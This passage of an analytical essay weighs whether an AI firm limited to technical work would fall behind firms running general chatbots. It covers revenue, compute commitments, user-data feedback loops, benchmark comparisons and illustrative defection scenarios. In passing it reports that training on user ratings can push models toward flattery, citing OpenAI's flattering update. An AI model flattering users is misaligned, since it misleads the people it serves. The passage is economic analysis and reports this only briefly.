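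That unspent money shows how much investors will supply when they expect growth. Anthropic then raised another $81 billion when it went public in November, enough to pay for nearly seven years of its research computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. A restricted firm could also pay for computing with outside capital if investors believed in its products, without first selling to the public.

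But investors' belief depends heavily on revenue. As OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn, some of its investors grew more worried about its finances, and the company recently cut the size of its funding round and its target valuation. A fall in R can therefore reduce K too, so a firm with little income from usage may also raise less from investors.

Some of the outside capital also comes from Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. In one lending arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Anthropic gets the chips years before its customers have paid for them, but those customers'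 future payments have to cover the rent.

### What the firms have promised to spend by 2030

OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, according to the Journal. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, that is about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. If revenue grew by 40% a year from $50 billion, it would total about $500 billion over those years. Investors and lenders would have to provide the other $250 billion, plus the money to pay staff. Revenue would need to grow by about 60% a year to cover the computing bill alone.

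Without growth, OpenAI's $130 billion in reserves would cover about three years of losses at the third quarter's rate of about $44 billion a year. This is only a rough guide to how fast it uses cash, since operating losses usually include non-cash costs such as shares given to staff.

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of this before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Revenue growth of about 20% a year from the third-quarter level would bring in that much. Anthropic would need more to cover its other costs and any later contracts, but the target is far less demanding than OpenAI's.

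These contracts can reverse the loop. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills remain. Most of its supplier contracts let it leave only if the supplier fails to deliver, though either side can cancel its deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could go bankrupt if growth came a year later than he planned for.

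The supply of computing capacity also limits how fast all the firms can grow at once. Epoch AI argues that for scaling to continue, the world would have to build computing capacity faster, when spending on it is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If every firm spends its growing revenue on the same chips, the price p rises and each dollar buys less research.

### Serving users against research

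Serving users also takes up chips that a firm could have used for research. Anthropic uses a single pool of computing power for training, research and serving, and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. It says customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing power available.

Suppose a firm has 100 chips and uses 30 of them to serve users. If demand rises by half before new chips arrive, serving needs 45, and research falls from 70 chips to 55, a loss of about a fifth. The firm could turn customers away to protect its research, but it would lose the income that was going to pay for the next chips.

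So far, most of the chips have gone to research. According to Epoch AI, serving customers made up 26% of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024. At Anthropic, serving made up at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. Tom's Hardware notes that the chip shortage may explain some of this, because a firm can't spend money on serving customers it has no chips for. Serving also became more efficient. Anthropic says its September model, Opus 5.5, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

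When a firm runs short of computing power, it can rent chips at short notice for a higher price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing bill of $9.9 billion. It says this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.71 in the third. Anthropic expects its use of short-term computing to increase further.

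How much this hurts a firm depends on the margin it earns on its users. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it served another dollar's worth of customers on chips that cost twice as much, it would spend about 30 cents and have about 70 cents left before paying its resellers. OpenAI spent about 49 cents per dollar in 2024. Serving extra users on chips at twice the price would have taken about 97 cents per dollar, so those users would have added almost nothing to its research budget while competing with its researchers for chips.

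Free users need chips but pay nothing directly. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude used at most $640 million of computing power in the first half of 2026, about 7% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI probably spends much more, because only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Its advertising business had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue by December, less than $3 a year for each person who doesn't subscribe. A firm limited to technical work would save the cost of serving free users, and would lose little income until some of them would have subscribed.

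### How much of the income comes from technical work

Consumers pay for less of the industry's research than ChatGPT's fame suggests. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that business customers now provide most of the company's revenue. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. At an assumed average of $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, slightly under half of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which fits his statement. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates that business customers provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue.

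Business use includes much that a restricted firm couldn't sell, such as drafting contracts, answering customers and preparing presentations. Neither company publishes what share of its revenue comes from coding or from science and engineering. Blake attributes OpenAI's growth among businesses to coding agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work (a product for office tasks), but doesn't say how much each contributed. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

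The range of possible answers is wide:

| Technical share of business revenue (assumed) | OpenAI, $ billion a year | Anthropic, $ billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 6 | 14 |
| Half | 13 | 29 |
| Three quarters | 19 | 43 |

Technical work would then account for between a sixth and a half of the two firms' combined revenue, or $20 billion to $62 billion a year. Coding is probably most of that work. Cursor, which sold almost entirely to programmers, had reached a $2 billion run rate when SpaceX announced its option to buy the company, a tenth of even the low end. Individuals who subscribe mainly to write code would add to the total.

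Technical customers are also concentrated enough that a firm without a famous product can reach them. About 250 organisations had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Some of those customers may resell Claude inside their own products, and losing one would hurt. But a firm can win 250 customers with a sales team and good results on the customers' own problems.

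A restricted firm would still have to win this business from companies that also sell general assistants. A bank that wants a coding tool for its programmers may also want help with reports for the rest of its staff, and a general assistant covers both under one contract. Cloud marketplaces strengthen the preference for a single contract, because a company can buy Claude through the account it already has with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A technical restriction would not stop a firm from listing its own models there, but the cloud companies sell competing models and can see a listed firm's prices and commercial terms.

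## Whether the firms with the most users have the best models

The companies that sell general assistants have very different numbers of users, so comparing them gives a rough test of the data loop. If the loop is strong, the firm with the most users should have the best model, and its lead should widen with each release. A firm with few users should fall behind even if it has good researchers. A firm that suddenly gains many users should improve faster once it has had time to train on their conversations.

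### Counting users and scoring models

There is no agreed way to count users. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, of monthly users across 25 markets in May 2026: 1.11 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. For smaller assistants it gives only market shares. ChatGPT's share is 46.4%, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion, so Grok's 3.3% is roughly 80 million users, DeepSeek's 3.2% is slightly fewer, and Meta AI's 2.5% is about 60 million.

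Companies report more users than Sensor Tower estimates. Google put the Gemini app at 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini raggiunge 650 milioni di utenti* (2025), while Sensor Tower estimated 285 million for that May. Google's count reached 950 million in July 2026, as DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* reports. The gap is largest for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that a billion people a month used Meta AI, mostly inside apps such as WhatsApp. Sensor Tower's estimate of 60 million presumably leaves out most of the use inside those apps.

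Estimates for Claude also vary. Sensor Tower's figures put its audience at 22% of ChatGPT's, but an app ranking in Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) puts it at 8%. The best comparison for Doubao, the assistant of the Chinese firm ByteDance, covers only iPhones. Doubao had more monthly iPhone users than Gemini between January and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*.

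The table below compares models' capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7 points is about half a year of progress. Scores shift slightly between editions as Epoch adds models.

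| Assistant (firm) | Earlier user count | Monthly users, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | Firm's best score, end of July 2025 | Firm's best score, early August 2026 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | About 400 million weekly (a16z, January 2025) | 1.11 billion | 147.5 | 161.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini (Google) | 285 million monthly (Sensor Tower, May 2025) | 662 million | 145.8 | 154.6 | 8.8 |
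| Claude (Anthropic) | 60 million monthly (Sensor Tower, December 2025) | 245 million | 143.0 | 162.5 | 19.5 |
| Grok (xAI, now SpaceX) | No comparable count | About 80 million | 146.9 | 153.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek | No comparable count | About 76 million | 142.0 | 154.4 | 12.4 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion monthly (Meta, May 2025) | About 60 million | 133.0 | 154.3 | 21.3 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | No comparable count | Ahead of Gemini on iPhones | Not rated | Not rated | – |

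The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 500 million in a year to 900 million in January 2026.

The table fits the data loop fairly well if Sensor Tower's user counts are right. For the six rated firms, the rank correlation between those counts and the 2026 scores is 0.66, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation falls to 0.31 if Meta AI has the billion users that Meta claims. Neither figure is reliable with only six firms, especially as the four lowest scores are within a point of each other and Epoch's margin of error is two or three points.

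The gains are a better test, because the loop is supposed to improve a firm's next model. Anthropic gained more than twice as much as Google with far fewer users, and DeepSeek also gained more than Google. Meta gained the most, which would fit the loop if we accept its own user count, but it started so far behind that it could improve a lot by copying methods that already worked elsewhere.

### Meta's audience and Llama 4

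Few firms were better placed than Meta to prove Zuckerberg right about the value of user feedback. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4. Its Maverick version scored 133.0 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released days earlier, scored 144.6. Part of the gap exists because Gemini reasoned at length before answering and Llama 4 did not. But a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which also answered without lengthy reasoning, scored 137.1.

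The way Meta presented Llama 4 made its reception worse. Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with a version that it had tuned for conversation and did not release, and the released version ranked far lower. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Meta could evidently make a model that people liked talking to, as it also did with its social characters, but this did not make it good at building models for other tasks.

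A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6, about 6 points behind the best model at the time. Llama 4 had been almost 12 points behind. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index of model ability, ranked Meta third among AI developers. Meta had an enormous audience both before and after its models improved, so the number of users can't explain the change. Between the two releases, Meta had put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work and spent heavily on hiring researchers from rivals.

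### Strong models from firms with few consumers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on Epoch's index when Anthropic released it in June 2024, more than a year before the company began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. In December 2025 Claude still had only 3% of the market by Sensor Tower's count, but Anthropic's best model was level with GPT-5.1 and about 5 points behind OpenAI's newest. Six months later Claude Fable 5 took first place.

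Data from new users is unlikely to explain this, although Claude's audience quadrupled in the months before. Much of the growth seems to have come from people leaving ChatGPT in March 2026, and Anthropic was already testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, so it would have had a few weeks at most to learn from them. The business customers who provide most of Anthropic's income contribute no conversations by default.

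Anthropic's users may be unusually valuable as a source of training data, though. Sensor Tower finds that they have stronger ties than others to GitHub, where programmers share code, and to LinkedIn. A million programmers who correct their assistant's code could teach a model more about technical work than a hundred million people asking for recipes. If so, the number of users is the wrong measure of how much a firm's user data can improve its models at that work.

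Another explanation for Anthropic's progress, which doesn't involve customers, is that AI is speeding up its research. Globaia, which publishes charts of global trends, summarises an investigation of Anthropic from the inside by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year on the company's version of Epoch's index before October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since then. METR's rough guess is that AI help with research accounts for 80% of the faster pace. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

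DeepSeek gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. It built R1 before it had a large user base, and its app topped Apple's download charts only after R1 came out in January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, the best model then available, a gap equal to less than three months of progress.

DeepSeek then had the users, and a strong loop should have helped it close the gap. Instead the gap grew:

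| DeepSeek model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 147.1 | 5.1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 6.6 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 12.5 |
| V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 154.4 | 162.5 | 8.1 |

The April gap is partly due to timing, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before. Against the previous best model, the gap would have been 9.3 points. A shortage of computing power is a more likely cause of DeepSeek's decline than anything to do with its users. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took about a seventh as many operations as training GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

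Grok shows that computing power can bring a firm without many users close to the best model. In July 2025 Grok 4 was within a point of the best model. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as many operations to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-5. But xAI did not stay near the top. Training on Cursor's data about programmers may have helped Grok 4.5, but it scored only 1.8 points more than Grok 4.20 had in February 2026, while the best score rose by about 6.

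### Google's fall and recovery

Google had more ways of reaching people than any other developer, through products such as its search engine and the Android phone system. The first Gemini model that Epoch rated came out in December 2023 and scored 9 points below GPT-4, which was already nine months old. Google first took the lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It took the lead again that November with Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI passed it about three weeks later.

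Over the following months, Gemini gained users while its ranking fell. By Google's count, the app grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to 950 million in July 2026. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers. Two of the firms ranked above it were Moonshot and Z.ai, Chinese firms whose assistants are not among the eight for which Sensor Tower gives market shares.

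Google recovered suddenly in late October 2026. On October 27, when Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (Infobae, *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios*, 2026). At first only a small group of cybersecurity specialists could use it. By the time Google opened Carbon to developers on November 10 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026), Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

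In October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini app had reached a billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). The app had gained only about 50 million users since July, so a jump in user data is unlikely to explain the sudden improvement. Google may have needed more than a year to turn earlier conversations into a better model, but a feedback loop that slow would be of little use against rivals who release new models every few weeks.

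### OpenAI, with both users and leading models

OpenAI is the example that best supports the data loop. Between September 2024 and early August 2026, its models set 10 of the 13 records that reasoning models set on Epoch's index. Over the same period, ChatGPT had far more users than any other assistant. It reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

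But OpenAI's leads got shorter as its audience grew. GPT-4 stayed at the top for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Conversations with the public could have helped only with the final stages of training, if at all, so OpenAI's longest lead came mostly from something other than those conversations.

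If the advantage from user data compounded, the second and third leads should have been longer than the first. Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record on Epoch's index passed from one developer to another. ChatGPT's market share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, though OpenAI kept setting records for most of that period.

### Which way the cause runs

People go to good models, so the firms with the best models would tend to have the most users even if conversations were worthless as training data. TecnoAndroid reports that Google's image model, Nano Banana, brought Gemini more than 23 million new users in 2025. DeepSeek gained its users because of R1. ChatGPT regained momentum after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*. But a leading model does not guarantee more use. The same article reports that people used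 Claude less in July and August, soon after Fable 5 had taken first place.

Some of the reasons people choose an assistant have nothing to do with the model:

- About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, where Google builds it into the phone. Gemini also grew quickly on iPhones, so Android is only part of the explanation.
- In a US survey described in PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026), 83% of people who had used an AI platform had tried ChatGPT and 48% had tried Gemini. Most people seem to start with one assistant and stop there.
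- In March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War, people in the United States removed the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate.

Better models attract more users, which makes the data loop look more powerful than it is, so a weak relation between users and capability is stronger evidence against the loop. Money has the same effect. Google and Meta have very large audiences and can afford more chips and researchers than most of their rivals, yet both spent long periods behind Anthropic. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, but it still gained 5 points on OpenAI over the following year.

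Differences in focus could hide a benefit from user data. Anthropic concentrated on programmers and professionals, whose work resembles the tests, while Google had to fit its models into search, email and phones. Google might have fallen further behind without its users. Comparing a few firms can't rule this out, but recent progress is usually explained without user data. Artificial Analysis, in its report on 2025, credits larger-scale reinforcement learning, more efficient model designs and new Nvidia hardware. It also found no sign that the race was consolidating, which a strong feedback loop would have encouraged.

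A weak loop would be hard to detect in any of these figures, because the margin of error in Epoch's scores equals about two months of progress and firms release their models at different times. If user conversations put OpenAI a month ahead of where it would otherwise be, the table would look much the same. But if the benefit were six months a year and accumulated, Anthropic could not have overtaken firms with several times as many users.

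### Votes on chat answers

These indexes mostly measure the technical gap. The October version of Artificial Analysis's index weights coding, science, office work and general knowledge at a quarter each, and none of its nine tests measures conversation, persuasion or reading a mood. User data could therefore give widely used assistants an advantage in dealing with people that the scores don't show.

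Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is closer to a test of that. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives its ranking for the last week of November 2026. Google's models are in the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder is fourth, and Anthropic's models fill the rest of the top ten. Google and Meta have two of the three largest audiences, if we accept Meta's count, so this order fits the data loop better than the technical scores do. But OpenAI, which has the most users, has no model in the top ten.

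The differences are also small. Google's best model has a rating of 1,527 and Anthropic's best has 1,507, so voters would choose Google's answer about 53% of the time. They would choose it about 56% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is in 22nd place with 1,488. Some of Google's lead may come from training on Arena's own data, of which Google has received a large share, rather than from data typed by Gemini's billion users.

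## What the loops add to the cost of staying restricted

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the others differ in users, money and focus all at once, so it is hard to tell from their scores what any one of these contributes. A formula can at least keep them apart. The one below is only an illustration, and most of the numbers that go into it are invented. It gives the number of months by which a restricted firm, R, trails an unrestricted firm, U, in technical ability:

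gap = m × log₂(K_U / K_R) + τ × F(N) − F_T(n).

K_U and K_R are the two firms' computing power for research. The logarithm is the number of times R's computing power would have to double to match U's, so a firm with a quarter of U's is two doublings behind. m is the number of months of progress that one doubling is worth. F(N) is what U learns from N general users, in months of progress on the things those users ask about, and τ is how much of that transfers to technical work. F_T(n) is what R learns from n technical users of its own, such as the engineers who buy its tools.

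The last term favors R, because U can sell coding tools too. If both firms learn equally from their technical customers, the two amounts cancel and F_T(n) should be zero.

### What a doubling of computing power is worth

Nobody has measured m for a single firm, but two rough calculations give a range.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, where spending on computing power also leads to better algorithms, this implies that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in computing power. If the same holds for a firm that has to discover everything for itself, then with half the leader's computing power it would reach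 each level of ability later than the leader, by the time the leader's computing power takes to double. OpenAI's committed spending on computing roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months, so m would be about 7.5.

In practice, followers copy leaders, which makes m smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so a seven-month lag puts m at about two months per doubling. This estimate is crude because the best Chinese model at a given time often came from another firm, which may have had more computing power. If so, the gap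 was smaller than 3.3 doublings and m is higher than 2.

Epoch AI doubts that copying could fully close a tenfold gap. A trick that helps both firms equally doesn't change the ratio between them, and the leaders read the followers' papers too. Even a firm that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Training on a stronger model's answers helps followers most. It may cut the computing power they need several times over, and by more if they care about only a few abilities. A restricted firm does care about only a few, but it would have to get those answers without breaking the rival's terms.

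The value of m also depends on how fast computing power grows across the field. If growth slowed so that the leaders' computing power doubled every 15 months, a firm with half as much would be 15 months behind by the first calculation, although its models would be no worse relative to the leaders' than before. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a slowdown of this sort will mean AI systems manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the recent trend suggests.

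### Three cases

Suppose U gains four months of progress from general users on the things they ask about, and R gains one month from its technical users. Both figures are invented. The table uses m = 2, with the result for m = 7.5 in brackets.

| Months | Equal budgets, transfer 0 | R has half the budget, transfer ¼ | Equal budgets, transfer −¼ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 0 | 2 (7.5) | 0 |
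| General users' data | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| R's own technical users | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gap | −1 | 2 (7.5) | −2 |

In the first case R is a month ahead, or level if U has a coding tool as good as R's. U's billion users don't improve its chemistry, and they have brought it no more research computing than R has. Only the second condition, equal research computing, is unlikely, because it requires investors or a government to give R about as much as the public gives U.

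In the second case, computing power accounts for most of the gap even with the lower value of m. For the data to matter as much, half of what general users teach would have to carry over to technical work. That is hard to reconcile with the Wall Street Journal's report that user signals did little for GPT-4o's science and reasoning. But nobody has measured τ or F(N) directly, and assuming that general users teach twelve months rather than four gives a data term of three months and a different answer.

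R's budget may also be less than half of U's. Estimates based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts put technical work at between a sixth and a half of their combined revenue. If R earned only a sixth of what U does and raised outside capital in the same proportion, it would be 2.6 doublings behind, which is five months at m = 2 and 19 at m = 7.5. But U has to spend some of its research computing on conversation, voice and pictures. If that takes a fifth, U's twofold advantage shrinks to 1.6-fold, which at m = 2 puts R about 1.4 months behind rather than 2.

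These are gaps at one moment, and the computing term can grow. If U triples its research computing every year and R only doubles its own, the ratio of U's computing to R's rises by half each year. That adds 1.2 months to the gap annually at m = 2 and 4.4 months at m = 7.5. U can fund this growth from its own revenue only if its revenue loop compounds. Otherwise it needs continued outside investment.

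The third case, negative transfer, appears to favor R. It can happen because training on ratings can discourage useful questions and encourage flattery. In Kongsilp's simulations, models tended to end up worse when failed attempts made up a larger share of their training data (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 runs). He also suspects that unbalanced training data narrows a model's skills even when every example is correct, which would be a problem for a firm whose users mostly ask about recipes and cover letters.

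However, a firm that notices the damage can stop training on the data, or train a separate model for technical customers. A negative τ therefore lasts only if the firm fails to measure the harm or accepts it because users like the result. OpenAI made both mistakes for a few days with its flattering update, but R should not count on a rival making them for years.

### The gap in dealing with people

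For skill with people, τ drops out of the formula, because general users teach conversation. With half the budget and m = 2, R would trail by 2 + 4 = 6 months, less whatever it learned about talking to engineers from its engineers' chats.

Six months is a misleading measure here, because R isn't trying to keep up. DeepSeek fixed most of R1-Zero's weakness at chat without asking users to judge answers. R could do the same if its rules allowed it, so any large gap in dealing with people would come mainly from the restriction. A smaller part of the gap would be hard to close with money, because it comes from conversations with a firm's current model, which Meta found more useful than conversations with older models.

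This gap reduces R's revenue only where it makes R lose technical customers, for example because R's model misreads a vague request. The lost revenue would then show up in K_R.

### Restricted alone and restricted together

Suppose R is the only restricted firm. Its rivals have users, revenue and current logs, and R bears the whole gap. Dropping the restriction wouldn't recover everything, because most users already seem to have settled on a rival's assistant. R would have to offer low prices or free use for a long time, which would take chips away from research. R can see the gap growing, which pushes it to defect, but the reward for defecting is uncertain and slow.

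If an effective treaty or law restricted every firm, no general assistant would be running, so F(N) would be zero everywhere and no firm would gain computing power from the public. The restriction would no longer put any firm at a disadvantage to the others, but all of them would lose the public's money. If research budgets halved across the industry, the higher value of m would be the right one, since there would be no richer firm to copy, and the whole field would run perhaps seven or eight months late.

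The arrangement is most vulnerable to the first firm that leaves it. That firm would start with no public users or logs, but it would also have no competitors for the public's business. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in between $56 billion and $98 billion a year from non-technical work, by the same rough split of their revenue. Suppose each restricted firm spends $12 billion a year on research computing, about Anthropic's rate in early 2026, and the firm that leaves puts 36 cents of each new dollar into research computing, as Anthropic did. If it earns $10 billion from the public in a year, its research computing rises by 30%, which is worth 0.8 months of progress at m = 2 and 2.8 months at m = 7.5. If it earns $50 billion, the gains are 2.6 and 9.9 months. Investors would probably supply some of this money in advance.

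If firms agreed tomorrow to do only technical work and later broke the rule, they would keep some of their earlier advantages. OpenAI would still have a famous name and a billion people who remember it. Its old logs would be worth much less, since Meta found that reward models went out of date within months. OpenAI's gain from reopening ChatGPT would therefore be mostly commercial, and larger than any other firm's.

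A rule could also miss some firms. If it covered only American developers, they would start with a seven-month lead, the average by which Chinese models have trailed. Halving a developer's budget would use up two months of that lead at m = 2 and all of it at m = 7.5.

### How the learning curve shapes the temptation

The defector also learns from its users, and how tempting that is depends on the shape of F(N). Two invented curves for the technical benefit illustrate this. On one, the benefit can never exceed two months, and the defector gains half of what remains every three months. On the other, each month of use adds a quarter of a month, without limit. In both cases, a second firm opens its own assistant six months after the defector does and learns equally fast.

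| Months since the first launch | Flattening: lead over firms that stay restricted | Flattening: lead over the second firm | Unlimited: lead over firms that stay restricted | Unlimited: lead over the second firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.0 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If learning from user data flattens out, the first firm to break the agreement gains little from the data, and gets most of that gain within half a year. Firms that follow gain just as quickly, and after two years the first firm has no lead left. A firm that expects the others to follow within months therefore has little reason to break the agreement for the data, even if nobody would punish it.

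If learning has no limit, the same threat is a much weaker deterrent. The second firm never makes up the six months it waited, so each firm wants to go first, and early. The second firm does even worse if people prefer the established assistant. If it attracts only half as much use as the first, the first firm's lead after two years is 3.75 months and growing by about an eighth of a month every month. With the same handicap but flattening learning, the lead is about a quarter of a month and shrinking. The same difference separates Hagiu and Wright's model, where learning stops, from Prüfer and Schottmüller's, where quality can always rise. If only one firm is restricted, it loses at most two months in total when learning flattens, but three months every year when learning has no limit.

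This kind of defection is easier to police than most. A firm can train a forbidden model in secret, but it can't learn from a hundred million members of the public without offering them something, and the other firms would know within a day. Gradual changes, such as a coding tool starting to answer questions on any subject, are harder to police.

Search engines are somewhere between the two curves, since each doubling of Bing's data improved results by about the same amount. With that kind of learning, a follower that gets as many new users per month as the leader slowly catches up, because the leader's six extra months of data become a smaller share of its total.

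### Models that learn on the job

Today's assistants mostly learn in batches, when a developer trains the next version. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (June 2025) argued that this is their main limitation. An employee improves by noticing her own mistakes, while a model starts every session from the same place. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending her away and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. If models could learn while they work, their copies could pool the lessons, and one system would be learning nearly every job in the economy at once. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent fairly quickly even if nobody improved its algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any office work.

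In the formula, this would raise F(N) and might remove its ceiling. It could also raise τ, because users would give the model long pieces of real work, including technical work, and the model could receive feedback on the results.

The replies to Patel mostly disputed the date and the method. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that such learning would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research. He described developers gradually moving to weekly and then daily rounds of training on real-world data. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer is already faster than that, for one kind of work. Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning on outside feedback and the model's own checks could work much as human learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees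 both as differences of degree, and models are improving on both. He added that if learning from few examples takes a great deal of computing, the takeover Patel imagined might be slower. A need for that much computing would shift part of the advantage from the firm with the most users to the firm with the most chips.

There is also a technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought Google's best-known attempt at a solution, Nested Learning, probably just made a model forget a little less.

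Patel's view of who would benefit has changed over time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected no runaway winner, because the first firm to make some progress would release it and the others would work out how it was done. He also expected diminishing returns. A thousand copies of a model working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would rarely see anything that the others had missed. He pointed out that earlier supposed flywheels, including chat users, had done very little to reduce competition.

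In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel predicted that being ahead would bring accelerating returns, because the best model would get the hardest work and the most feedback and so improve faster. Firms would also feel pressure to release early. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February but released it to the public only in June, and a competitor with a worse model could have spent those four months learning from real use.

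These two positions are closer than they seem, because most of the 2026 essay's argument about profits concerns what a model learns about one customer. Replacing that model would be like firing an employee with months of knowledge of the company, so the provider could charge more. A customer can find it hard to switch providers even if the millionth copy adds nothing for anyone else. In the formula, this effect raises U's revenue, and so K_U, while F(N) can stay flat. It would work for R too, since an engineering company that had trained R's model for a year would be just as reluctant to leave.

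The December argument about the millionth consultant may also apply poorly to research. Consultants often meet the same problems as each other, but chemists doing their jobs properly should be working on different ones. If so, learning from science and engineering levels off later than learning from office work, and the copies that matter most to R's competitiveness are those doing technical work. R can have those copies without a general assistant, though U could have more of them.

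It is still unclear whether pooled lessons from office work would help with technical work. Patel relays researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised copies might be deployed to do different jobs and return their lessons to a shared model. If each lesson is mostly knowledge of one trade, R loses little by missing the lessons from accounting. R loses more if the copies also bring back a general skill, such as noticing when a long task has gone wrong.

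### What learning on the job has achieved by late 2026

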